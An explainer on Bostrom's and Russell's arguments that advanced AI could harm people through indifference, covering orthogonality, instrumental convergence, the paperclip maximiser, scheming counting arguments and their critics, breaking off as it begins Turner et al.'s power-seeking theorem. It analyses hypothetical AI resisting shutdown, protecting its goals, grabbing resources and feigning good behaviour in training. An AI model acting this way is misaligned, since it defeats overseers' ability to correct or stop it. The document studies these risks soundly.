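# Bostrom's and Russell's arguments that advanced AI could pursue goals indifferent to human welfare

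## What do Bostrom and Russell argue?

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who worked for many years at Oxford, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, have each argued that a very capable AI system could do people great harm without hating them, simply by pursuing a goal that doesn't take their welfare into account. Bostrom made his argument in a 2012 paper and in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, made his in *Human Compatible* (2019) and several later essays. They reach similar conclusions by different reasoning, so an objection to one argument may not apply to the other.

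Bostrom and Russell both write about agents, meaning anything that perceives and acts. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, counts people, robots, companies and even thermostats as agents. An agent's objective is whatever its actions aim at. Economists and AI researchers represent objectives precisely by giving every possible outcome s a number U(s), its utility. The ideal agent picks the action a with the highest expected utility, which is the sum over all outcomes of P(s | a) × U(s), where P(s | a) is the probability of outcome s if the agent does a. On this account, intelligence is skill at making that choice. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses the word in much the same way, to mean skill at predicting, planning and fitting means to ends. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains of interest. None of these definitions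 requires consciousness or feeling.

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else, as a commuter wants petrol in order to get to work. An agent is indifferent to people if their welfare has little or no weight among its final goals, and so makes little or no difference to U(s) in the notation above. Such an agent has no reason to choose between two plans with the same expected utility, even if one of them injures a thousand people.

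Indifference is easily confused with malice and instrumental hostility. A building crew that pours concrete over an ants' nest is indifferent if it doesn't take the ants into account at all. A man who slashes his neighbour's tyres to make him suffer acts from malice, because harm is his final goal. A burglar who has nothing against a night watchman but ties him up to get to the safe shows instrumental hostility.

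The cases differ in what happens when circumstances change. If the ants move, the crew does not go after them, and if the watchman goes home, the burglar loses interest in him, but the man with the knife will come looking for his neighbour's new car. An agent can be both indifferent and instrumentally hostile, since indifference describes its final goals and instrumental hostility describes its conduct. If an agent gives people no weight, nothing in its goals restrains it once they get in its way. Most of the worst scenarios that Bostrom and Russell describe have this form.

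### Bostrom's argument

Put as premises and a conclusion, Bostrom's reasoning runs as follows.

1. More or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. It allows for a superintelligence whose final goal gives human welfare no weight.
2. A few instrumental goals serve a wide range of final goals: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and gaining resources. Many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
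3. People consist of matter that an agent could use, they depend on resources that it could use, and they may try to stop it.
4. The first superintelligence may gain so large a lead that nobody can effectively oppose it.
5. So a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight would, in many situations, have reason to take what people need or to get rid of them, and it might be able to do so.

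The 2012 paper is mostly about the orthogonality and convergence theses, and the point about people as resources and threats appears in one footnote. Bostrom treats the decisive lead as a special case, in which an agent with fairly unbounded goals is in a position to become the first superintelligence, and he develops it much further in the 2014 book. The conclusion depends heavily on this lead, because without it an indifferent system might still do damage, but other systems and human institutions would have a chance to contain it. Bostrom also concedes that an agent unsure whether powerful rivals exist faces strategic considerations that nobody yet fully understands and that may seriously qualify his examples.

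The conclusion depends on which agents people build, because the orthogonality thesis is only a claim about which agents are possible. Bostrom thinks designers could, with deliberate effort, make a superintelligence that values human welfare, but that a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi (or, in his best-known example, to make paperclips) would probably be technically easier to build. Any estimate of how likely the bad outcome is relies heavily on this claim about ease, which the 2012 paper does little to support.

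### Russell's argument

Russell starts from what he calls the standard model, in which engineers define an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. A route planner, for example, minimises a quantity such as travel time, and a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, maximises a numerical reward. Control theorists, statisticians and economists work in the same way, which is part of why the approach seems natural.

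1. Engineers build machines that optimise a fixed objective supplied by people.
2. Outside games and laboratories, people cannot state their objectives completely and correctly.
3. A more capable machine achieves the objective it has more fully, and it takes steps in advance to secure it, such as acquiring resources and guarding against interference.
4. So the more capable such machines become, the more harm an error in the objective can do, and in the end people may lose control.

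Russell stresses that this argument does not require the machine to form purposes of its own, since the fixed objectives "will be ones that we ourselves have inserted". In his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he offers social media as a present-day case. The algorithms that choose what users see typically maximise clicks or a similar measure. Russell argues that they learn to change the users as well as the recommendations, because people with more predictable tastes are easier to satisfy. The support he cites is a magazine article he co-wrote, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the mechanism than as proof of it.

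Russell's favourite comparison for the problem of specifying objectives is King Midas, who in the Greek myth asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and then could not eat. The god who granted the wish bore him no grudge. Midas had left something out of his request, and the god was powerful enough to fulfil it exactly as stated. A less powerful god would have left him time to reconsider. Russell returned to the comparison in New Delhi in February 2026, where he traced the danger to "a combination of misalignment and competence", according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026).

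The gorilla problem, which Russell named in *Human Compatible*, is about power. Gorillas and humans share ancestors, but the human line became more intelligent. Gorillas now survive where people let them, and their own wishes have very little effect on this. *If We Succeed* argues more generally that intelligence gives humans power over other species and that people are going to build systems more intelligent than themselves, so they face the problem of keeping power forever over something more powerful than they are. In a September 2026 interview, NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell added that people may be unable to describe how a superintelligence would defeat them. He compared them to a chimpanzee, which cannot work out how humans might wipe out its species because it has no notion of a nuclear weapon.

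By itself, the gorilla problem shows only that the weaker party's fate depends on the stronger one. Humans have destroyed gorilla habitat and have also set up reserves to protect it, depending on what they wanted. The Midas comparison is meant to explain why a stronger party might want the wrong thing even if people built it.

### Where the two arguments differ

Bostrom reasons about the space of all possible minds. He describes human minds as a small cluster in that space, so tight that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. Artificial minds could lie almost anywhere else, and he thinks it is a mistake to expect them to have human motives. Russell criticises one method of engineering and makes no claim about possible minds in general. His criticism would still apply even if most possible minds were kind, provided that engineers kept building optimisers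 with flawed objectives.

Bostrom's and Russell's arguments are therefore open to different objections. A critic of Bostrom could try to show that high intelligence brings moral concern with it, or that current training methods rarely produce indifferent agents. Evidence about training would not refute the orthogonality thesis, but it would make the thesis much less relevant in practice. A critic of Russell could try to show that engineers can state objectives well enough, or that they no longer build machines with fixed objectives.

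Bostrom and Russell also differ in their remedies. No change of method can make the orthogonality thesis false, so Bostrom still has to get the right goal into the machine. Russell recommends dropping the standard model and proposes three principles for machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from human behaviour.

Russell's description fits chatbots awkwardly because nobody writes out a full objective for their conduct. Developers train them on a vast body of human text and then reinforce the answers that people rate highly. Russell still sees a faulty objective here. In ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, an Estonian interview from late 2026, he complains that chatbots have learned from this training to tell users what they want to hear, true or not, and he again recommends systems that are never entirely certain of their objective. The fixed objective for chatbots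 is approval, which is a poor proxy for what people want when the truth is unwelcome.

### Forerunners

Much of this argument predates Bostrom and Russell. Alan Turing told an audience in Manchester in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, came close to Russell's premise about objectives in 1960, when he warned that anyone who uses a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines. He called it the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced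 AI systems would show certain "basic drives" unless their designers counteracted them. Bostrom credits him with the idea behind instrumental convergence but dislikes the word "drive", because most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return without having a drive to do it. Also in 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave the best-known summary of the position when he wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else.

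### Where both authors stand now

Russell has become blunter. He served as an expert witness for Elon Musk in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its turn to profit. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes his pre-trial testimony of 2 December 2025, in which he was asked whether there is any scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction. He offered no figure of his own and said he did not know where other people's estimates, such as 25%, came from. He thought people would accept a risk nearer to 1 in 100 million per year, and that nothing company heads or other experts had said gave a reason to believe the true risk was anywhere near that low.

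The comparison sets a one-off probability against a yearly rate, so an exact ratio between the two means little. But the gap remains large under any reasonable conversion. A 25% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.25% a year, roughly 250,000 times Russell's threshold. The comparison cannot show that 25% is the right number.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*, OpenAI asked the court to exclude Russell's evidence, calling it "speculative" and "alarmist". On 30 April 2026 the judge ruled that he could not discuss extinction or catastrophe at trial, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). He testified a few days later, but because of that ruling the trial did not test his views on extinction.

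In February 2026, Russell briefly stated the indifference argument to the news agency AFP. Forster (2026), in *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, quotes him on the risk of AI systems taking control, with human civilisation as "collateral damage in that process", meaning harm that nobody aims at. His later interviews lean more towards instrumental hostility. He told NDTV, in *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, that AI systems have "a very strong self-preservation instinct" and might act against people whom they perceived as a threat. In Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*, he imagines systems taking over the internet so that switching them off would do people too much harm. "Instinct" is a stronger word than his argument needs. On the reasoning in *If We Succeed*, a machine would protect itself only because it cannot achieve its objective once it is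 switched off.

Bostrom has moved in a direction that surprised many of his readers. He now calls himself a "fretful optimist", in an interview that Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk* quotes. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of people now alive count, which philosophers call a person-affecting stance. Suppose that the average person has 40 years left, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability x that everyone dies at once, existing people gain expected years of life whenever

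(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, whenever x is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400. If remaining life expectancy rose only to 60 years, the same calculation would put the limit at about 33%.

Bostrom also models delaying launch, as an alternative to launching at once or never. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people go on dying of other causes. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives a best delay of roughly nine years. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay is about eight months. His practical conclusion, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to reach the capability quickly and then perhaps pause before full deployment.

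Bostrom has not withdrawn his 2012 argument. He still allows for catastrophic misalignment, and he told the Swiss site Watson, in *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années*, that the problem of aligning AI with human values is far from solved and that the risk remains considerable. But he now weighs that risk against the harm of forgoing AI. Russell accuses governments of letting companies play Russian roulette with everyone on Earth. Bostrom answers that developing AI is more like surgery for a fatal illness, because a patient who declines the operation dies of the disease, whereas a person who declines to play roulette is unharmed. That is a fair point for people now alive, but it is much weaker once future generations count, because they stand to lose everything in an extinction and would not share the present generation's illness.

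In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes this his first complaint, and he finds the narrow focus odd in an author whose earlier work did so much to draw attention to the far future. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a gamble, and he doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. Finally, he accuses Bostrom of leaving himself room for deniability, since Bostrom can always reply that he was only working out what one moral perspective implies.

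That last charge is only partly fair. Bostrom states the restriction openly, leaves the impersonal perspective for later work, and writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But he also offers a slogan that policymakers could easily take as advice. The complaint about consent is harder for him to answer, because his models compare expected years of life and leave out the question of who may take the risk on everyone else's behalf.

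## Can a system be highly intelligent and not care about people?

The orthogonality thesis is meant to rebut a common first reaction to the paperclip example, that no system clever enough to take over the world would be stupid enough to fill it with paperclips. Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes", which means that an agent's level of intelligence doesn't determine its final goal, and nearly any combination of the two could exist. A highly intelligent agent might have the goal of curing malaria, or of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

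The answer depends largely on the definition of "intelligence". Bostrom uses the word to mean only skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. He leaves out good judgement about which goals are worth pursuing because he wants to forecast what powerful systems would do, and a system could be powerful without that judgement.

Bostrom allows some exceptions to his orthogonality thesis. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. An agent has a goal only if that goal connects with how the agent makes decisions, and the connection may take processing power and perhaps some intelligence. A mind that can rewrite itself and urgently desires to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, calls the thesis false in its literal form. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence,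 and goals so complex that describing them would take five planets' worth of material. These exceptions don't rule out indifference to people, since a goal such as making paperclips is simple and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

### Hume, Parfit and the meaning of intelligence

The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Believing that it is raining won't make someone fetch an umbrella unless they also want to stay dry. People who expect a superintelligence to become moral often imagine that learning certain truths would change what it wants. If Hume is right, that need not happen. A machine could know that people suffer but have no desire that makes this knowledge matter to its choices.

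Philosophers still argue about Hume's view, so Bostrom describes three ways in which his thesis could be true without it. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any pull from its beliefs, as when a gambler believes he ought to go home, feels the force of that belief, and stays at the table. An agent might also become highly intelligent, brilliant at engineering for example, without ever acquiring the motivating beliefs. Or someone might build a system that has nothing much like human beliefs and desires but still searches very effectively for ways to reach a goal. The first possibility is the least speculative, because people already behave that way, and the third is the most speculative, with no design offered by Bostrom for such a system.

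Bostrom also borrows an example from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference. This man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. On a Sunday he would choose great suffering on Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday, although when Tuesday comes he minds the suffering as much as anyone would. Parfit thought the preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that and says only that the man need not be unintelligent, since he could be very good at planning his life so that his pain falls on Tuesdays.

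Bostrom treats morality the same way. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them will necessarily act on them, a machine could predict and plan flawlessly while lacking the further faculty this understanding requires. The more Bostrom leaves out of "intelligence", the easier it is to combine intelligence with any goal, but the more reason a critic has to ask whether what remains would be enough to outwit humanity.

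### Armstrong's argument that such agents can exist

Bostrom mostly answers objections to the claim that highly intelligent agents could have almost any final goal. Armstrong, who worked at the same Oxford institute, tries to show it directly. He begins with AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described mathematically. AIXI picks the actions that maximise a reward signal, and up to a finite constant it does this better than any other agent. The mathematics is the same whatever the reward is for. Since a designer can turn any measurable goal into a reward signal, one AIXI could in theory maximise paperclips and another human happiness.

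No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines an agent like it, with impossible resources, designing a machine that could exist in the real world and would pursue the same goal. If the design works, a highly intelligent physical agent with that goal is possible.

A sceptic can reply that the design might not work. Armstrong has no proof that it would, but he points out how much the sceptic then has to believe. The sceptic must hold that, for some goal G, a society with a million years, vast resources and deep knowledge of AI would fail to build an efficient system that pursues G, and that no course of evolution or reinforcement learning could produce one. The sceptic must also hold that even a rich human society determined to achieve G could not act effectively towards it. Armstrong finds this last claim contrary to everything known about human nature, since people will do almost anything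 at gunpoint without becoming less intelligent.

Armstrong adds an argument about superintelligence that relies on oracles, which are systems that accurately answer questions about the consequences of possible actions. A human-level AI with goal G could ask an oracle what each option would lead to, then choose the best option for G. Armstrong counts the AI and oracle together as a superintelligence with goal G, so anyone who denies the thesis must also deny that people could ever build an oracle. The combination may be weaker than he suggests, because a human-level AI can only ask about plans it thinks of, unless the oracle also proposes plans.

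Armstrong doesn't claim to have proved the thesis for systems that people could build. He says that, for designers, it is mainly a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

### Does the argument use two senses of intelligence?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) accept that superintelligent AI could escape human control and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal (the orthogonality thesis). But they think these claims are true only for different senses of "intelligence". To escape control, a system would need general intelligence, like a person's but greater. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a fixed goal. In their view, an argument that combines the two claims is invalid because it changes the meaning of "intelligence" partway through.

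Müller and Cannon then test whether both claims can hold under a single meaning of "intelligence". People can reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them for ethical reasons, so a system with greater general intelligence should be able to do so too. A purely instrumental system, by contrast, looks harmless. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, is superhuman at Go but never considers anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to step outside the game and realise, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that could do this would not also ask whether winning at Go matters. They find it arbitrary that the standard argument allows an improved Go program to think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but not to think that winning by better play is more honourable.

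Häggström, who criticised Bostrom's recent paper on timing, defends him on this point. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he replies that the program could consider each of these thoughts without accepting it. A very intelligent system can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and will reject the idea because it is false. It can also consider whether killing everyone has negative utility, but if utility means the number of Go games won, and the killing doesn't change that number, that claim is false too.

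Häggström does not think that reflection would usually change a system's goal, because the system would judge any new goal by its present one. He imagines a paperclip maximiser that considers adopting the goal of preserving ecosystems instead. It would choose whichever goal led to more paperclips, which in most situations would mean keeping the one it has. It would switch if a much more powerful AI captured it and threatened to destroy every paperclip it could find, but promised a permanent heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips in return for a change of goal.

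This reply answers the charge of equivocation, because instrumental intelligence is now broad enough to serve in both premises. But it assumes that the system has one stable goal and knows clearly what it is. Häggström suggests that people change their aims partly because they do not know their final goals clearly, if they have any. A machine with a jumble of half-formed aims might revise them as people do, though not necessarily in people's favour. The reply also assumes that "negative" and "better" have no meaning for the system apart from its own goal. A moral realist, who believes in objective moral truths, would deny that.

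Müller and Cannon are closer to Bostrom in practice than their conclusion suggests. They accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly, but they deny that such an AI would have general superintelligence.

### Would a superintelligence discover morality and obey it?

The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued in 1978 that consistency requires every agent to respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. Armstrong mentions at least one researcher who takes this as a starting point for the morality of machines. But a paperclip maximiser can act to produce paperclips without claiming any rights for itself, and then it doesn't contradict itself by ignoring the rights that others claim.

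Häggström identifies three claims a moral realist would need to conclude that any sufficiently intelligent agent would act morally. There must be an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn what it is, and any such agent that knows it must be compelled to act on it. Philosophers dispute all three. Someone who thought the first 70% likely, and each of the others 70% likely given the ones before it, would put the chance that all three hold at about a third (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34).

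Even then, people would be safe only if the true morality favoured their survival. Häggström recalls a passage in *Superintelligence* in which Bostrom supposes that hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter, is true. A machine that acted on it would have strong reason to turn all available matter into whatever arrangement yields the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains produce pleasure inefficiently. Bostrom considered a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe is used to maximize pleasure. Such a machine would count human pleasure like any other, so it would not be indifferent to people, but it would still have reason to use their atoms for something that produced more pleasure.

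Häggström concedes that his defence of stable goals is partly circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can keep a final goal such as making paperclips, which is what the moral realist questions. He is sceptical of the three claims but does not rule them out. He argues that they would lower the risk without removing it. To feel safe on moral realist grounds alone, a person would have to be nearly certain of all three claims and of what morality requires.

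### Do intelligence and values develop together?

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel rejects any separation of intelligence from values. He argues that the two evolved together in living things because animals needed to learn what mattered for their survival. Vision, for example, picks out dangers and opportunities and ignores most of the background.

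Heylighen thinks that any real-world intelligence needs filters like these because of the frame problem, the difficulty of finding out which facts and consequences are relevant without examining all of them. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a game of chess could unfold in roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways, more than there are particles in the universe. The real world doesn't even have a fixed list of moves, so a machine that judged every possible plan against one fixed goal would never finish. According to Heylighen, language models avoid this problem because they learn from human writing which continuations are plausible, and these are usually morally acceptable too. For example, a chatbot designing an efficient paperclip factory would not propose using people as a raw material.

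Heylighen's chess example also counts against his argument. Game-playing programs beat every human player without examining 10⁸⁸ games because they have learned which moves are worth examining, and learning this requires no concern for anyone's welfare. An intelligent system does need some way to pick out what is relevant, but what is relevant depends on its goal. Heylighen would answer that such shortcuts tend to work only in the domain they come from, which is a fair challenge to anyone who imagines a paperclip maximiser as a scaled-up chess program. But he does not show that every filter general enough for the open world must include concern for people. Evolution, his main example, also produced leopards, which are good at spotting antelopes but don't care about their welfare.

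His claim about language models is narrower and more plausible. A system that learns from human text may well acquire its values along with its knowledge. But he says that the texts are highly unlikely to include criminal plans, when crime novels and court records are full of them. Even if he is right about what language models tend to be like, other ways of building AI might produce highly intelligent agents with quite different goals.

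### From possible to likely

Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that in practice it might be hard to give a superintelligence any particular goal, whether arbitrary or respectful of people. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who worry about AI lose sight of this. According to the post, they defend the modest claim that an indifferent superintelligence could exist, then rely on a stronger claim that makes hostile AI seem more likely than they have shown.

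The usual argument that advanced AI is likely, and not just able, to be indifferent to people is a counting argument. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a critical post from May 2026, sets it out roughly as follows. A superintelligence could have any of a vast number of goals, and only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with human survival. Unless there is good reason to think that training strongly selects for that fraction, the system's goals will probably fall outside it. The argument has some intuitive force because a goal has to get a great deal right to protect people, but leaving them out is enough to make it indifferent to them.

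In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Pope and Belrose (2024) criticize the researcher Joe Carlsmith's version of the counting argument, which is about scheming. An AI schemes when it behaves well in training in order to pursue some other goal later. Carlsmith argues that many different goals could lead a system to scheme and only a few would make it honestly well behaved, which gives us a reason to expect scheming. Pope and Belrose reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything useful.

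Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers after researchers trained it on 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. The number of functions that get those 992 sums right has about 430 million digits, and almost all of these functions give wrong answers on the other pairs. The network still solved new problems, although counting functions would lead us to expect it to memorise its examples and fail on everything else. Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced networks that do fail in this way by deliberately rewarding failure on new examples, and found them close to the networks that ordinary training reaches. Ordinary training avoids these failing networks, so it is very different from choosing at random among the networks that fit the training examples.

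Pope and Belrose trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that equal ignorance about several outcomes justifies giving them equal probabilities. (The name has nothing to do with indifference to people.) *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* illustrates the problem using Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. Picking the chord's two ends at random gives a probability of 1/3, picking a random point on a radius and drawing the chord through it at right angles gives 1/2, and picking the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle gives 1/4. The question has no answer until someone specifies how the chord is chosen, and the same may be true of questions about a future AI's goals.

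Pope and Belrose also doubt that an AI has a separate slot for its goal, which training could fill with almost any goal. In their view, talk of goals summarises patterns of behaviour, so a system that behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet has the right goals in every sense that matters. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. That estimate is very confident, given that they leave open how a system's learned patterns carry over to unfamiliar situations, and a system with far more power than people would be in one.

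One commenter on the post argued that the comparison with addition overlooks scheming. A network that has learned the wrong function gives wrong answers on new sums, but a capable schemer gives the right answers whatever its goal, because it knows its trainers want to see them. Its good results in training are therefore weak evidence about its goal. The commenter doubted that this describes current language models well, so the objection mainly concerns more capable systems.

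Other defenders gave up the assumption that all goals are equally probable. They pointed out that simpler functions correspond to more settings of a network's parameters, so a count of settings correctly predicts that networks will generalise. Simple goals might have a similar advantage, and concern for human welfare is not a simple goal. But a critic in the same discussion objected that if some goals are much more probable than others, it is hard to see what the counting contributes.

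The chance that a system is indifferent to people depends on how likely each possible goal is, as well as on how many of those goals are indifferent. Suppose there are a million possible goals and only 100 of them give people real weight. If all are equally likely, the chance of an indifferent system is 99.99%. If training instead makes each of those 100 goals 100,000 times as likely as each of the rest, the chance falls to about 9%.

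In the discussion under *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, one defender of such arguments replied that on almost any reasonable way of dividing up the possibilities, friendly goals remain a tiny share unless someone builds very specific information into the weights. The post's author answered that only a vanishing fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet it is not that hard to create a selection process that favours legs. Training is also a selection process, and developers do build specific information about people into it. The small share of friendly goals is therefore a reason not to expect concern for people to arise by accident, but it is little guide to what developers will get when they try to produce it.

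Bostrom's conclusion needs the further premise that the methods people use to build a superintelligence will probably leave it with final goals in which human welfare has little or no weight. Bostrom's claim that simple goals are easier to build is one version of this premise, and Russell's claim that engineers will supply flawed objectives can support another. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares hold a third version. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of their view, summarises it as the claim that training methods like today's will produce alien entities with preferences very different from human ones, and objects that this claim does not rest on evidence.

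These are all claims about engineering. Training acts directly on a system's behaviour, so a developer who rewards considerate behaviour may produce a system that cares about people, or one that has learned when such behaviour is rewarded.

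## Why would a harmless goal lead a system to harm people?

Indifference to people does not by itself make a system dangerous, as a pocket calculator shows. The orthogonality thesis alone leaves open that a superintelligence whose only final goal was to calculate the digits of pi would do nothing else, but Bostrom expects it to do much more. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that a few instrumental goals would make success more likely "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

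Bostrom offers the thesis as a way to predict what an agent will do when nobody knows what it ultimately wants. If competent designers chose its goal, an observer can expect it to pursue that goal. If engineers copied it from a human brain, it may have kept human motives. Without either clue, the observer can still ask what almost any agent would find useful. This helps predict the agent's aims but not its methods, since a superintelligence might achieve those aims in ways no human would think of.

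### Five goals that serve almost any other

An agent with a long-term goal can usually do more to achieve it if the agent continues to exist. Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. The robot can't do this if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to keep running whether or not it minds being off. This reason no longer applies once the agent's work is done, or if continuing to exist wouldn't help it achieve its goal.

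Bostrom next lists keeping one's final goals unchanged, which he calls goal-content integrity. An agent has reason to do this because, as Häggström explained, it judges any new goal by its present one. For software, this may matter more than survival, because a program can copy itself, and stopping one copy does little to hinder the goal if another copy keeps pursuing it.

Bostrom grants several exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others inspect that goal, because nobody would make a deal with it otherwise. It might change its goals because others want it to, or because it already wants to have a certain character, such as being compassionate. It might also delete part of a goal that takes up a lot of storage and will almost never affect a decision. People sometimes change their goals on purpose too. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide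 to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake.

Better reasoning leads to better decisions, so most agents would gain from cognitive enhancement. But intelligence has costs, and an agent with reliable advisers may not need much of its own. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for good and then digests part of its brain. (He has noticed something similar in colleagues who get tenure.)

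Better technology lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same materials, although what counts as better depends on the agent. The handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms may have had sound instrumental reasons, because the looms would make their skills obsolete. Bostrom expects the technologies useful to a singleton, his term for a superintelligence without serious rivals, to include self-replicating space probes. Even a singleton might avoid an invention that could threaten its stability.

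The last item is resources. People often want wealth for comfort or status, but Bostrom argues that a machine with neither motive could still want more than enough computing power to run on. With mature technology, an agent can turn matter and energy into computers, backups and defences, which help with almost any goal. Even an agent that cared only about one planet could use material from other stars to plan better for that planet and to guard it. Getting the material would take few of the agent's existing resources, because it would only have to build the first self-copying probe. An agent without such technology may not find the effort worthwhile, and one whose rivals have already claimed everything may have nothing left to take.

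Most of these exceptions come from the effort and resources an action requires, or from the presence of other agents. Both would limit an agent less if it were far ahead of everyone else, so the thesis is strongest for the kind of agent Bostrom worries about most.

### The paperclip maximiser

Suppose a company puts a superintelligent system in charge of a factory and gives it one final goal: to maximize the total number of paperclips. The factory makes a million a day. The company plans to switch the system off after a year, when the factory will have made 365 million.

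The system works out that keeping the factory running for a century would produce 36.5 billion paperclips, a hundred times as many. Even if a failed attempt to prevent the switch-off would end production at once, the attempt would be worth making, by the system's own standard, if it had more than a 1% chance of success. The same reasoning applies if the company plans to have the system make staples instead, since either plan means fewer paperclips.

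More computing power would help the system find better plans, and better machines would produce more paperclips from each tonne of steel. When the steel runs out, the system has reason to get more, and then to look for other materials. People might switch it off or build a rival, and they use land, energy and matter that it could use to make paperclips. Its goal gives it no reason to avoid harming them, even though it never develops a wish to hurt anyone.

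The system's behaviour would not have to look threatening at first. While the company supplies steel and electricity, cooperating may well be the best way to make paperclips. Bostrom warns that if such an agent ever expected to do better by destroying humanity, it would change its conduct immediately, even though its goal had stayed the same.

Asking for fewer paperclips may not make the goal safe. Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is to make just 32. After making them, it can't be perfectly sure that it counted correctly or that each one meets the specification. Suppose success is worth 1 to the agent and failure 0, and it is 99.9% sure that it succeeded. Its expected utility is then 0.999. Another check might raise this to 0.9999, and a further one to 0.99999. Each gain is a tenth of the one before, but a maximiser will pursue any gain if no other action offers a larger one, so it may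 keep acquiring equipment to run more tests.

This works only if extra checks use up nothing the agent cares about. With a penalty of 0.0001 for each check, the agent would make the first of those two checks, which gains 0.0009, and skip the other, which gains 0.00009. An agent content with any plan at least 99% likely to succeed would not check at all. So a modest goal does not guarantee modest behaviour, but combining it with a penalty for using resources, or a willingness to accept a good enough plan, might. The designers would still have to make the penalty cover everything people would mind losing.

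### A theorem about keeping options open

Bostrom argues from examples, so a critic can ask whether he picked convenient ones. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove a version of the thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing an action at each step. The next state depends only on the present state, the action and possibly chance. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the optimal policy collects the most reward.

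They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by averaging over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

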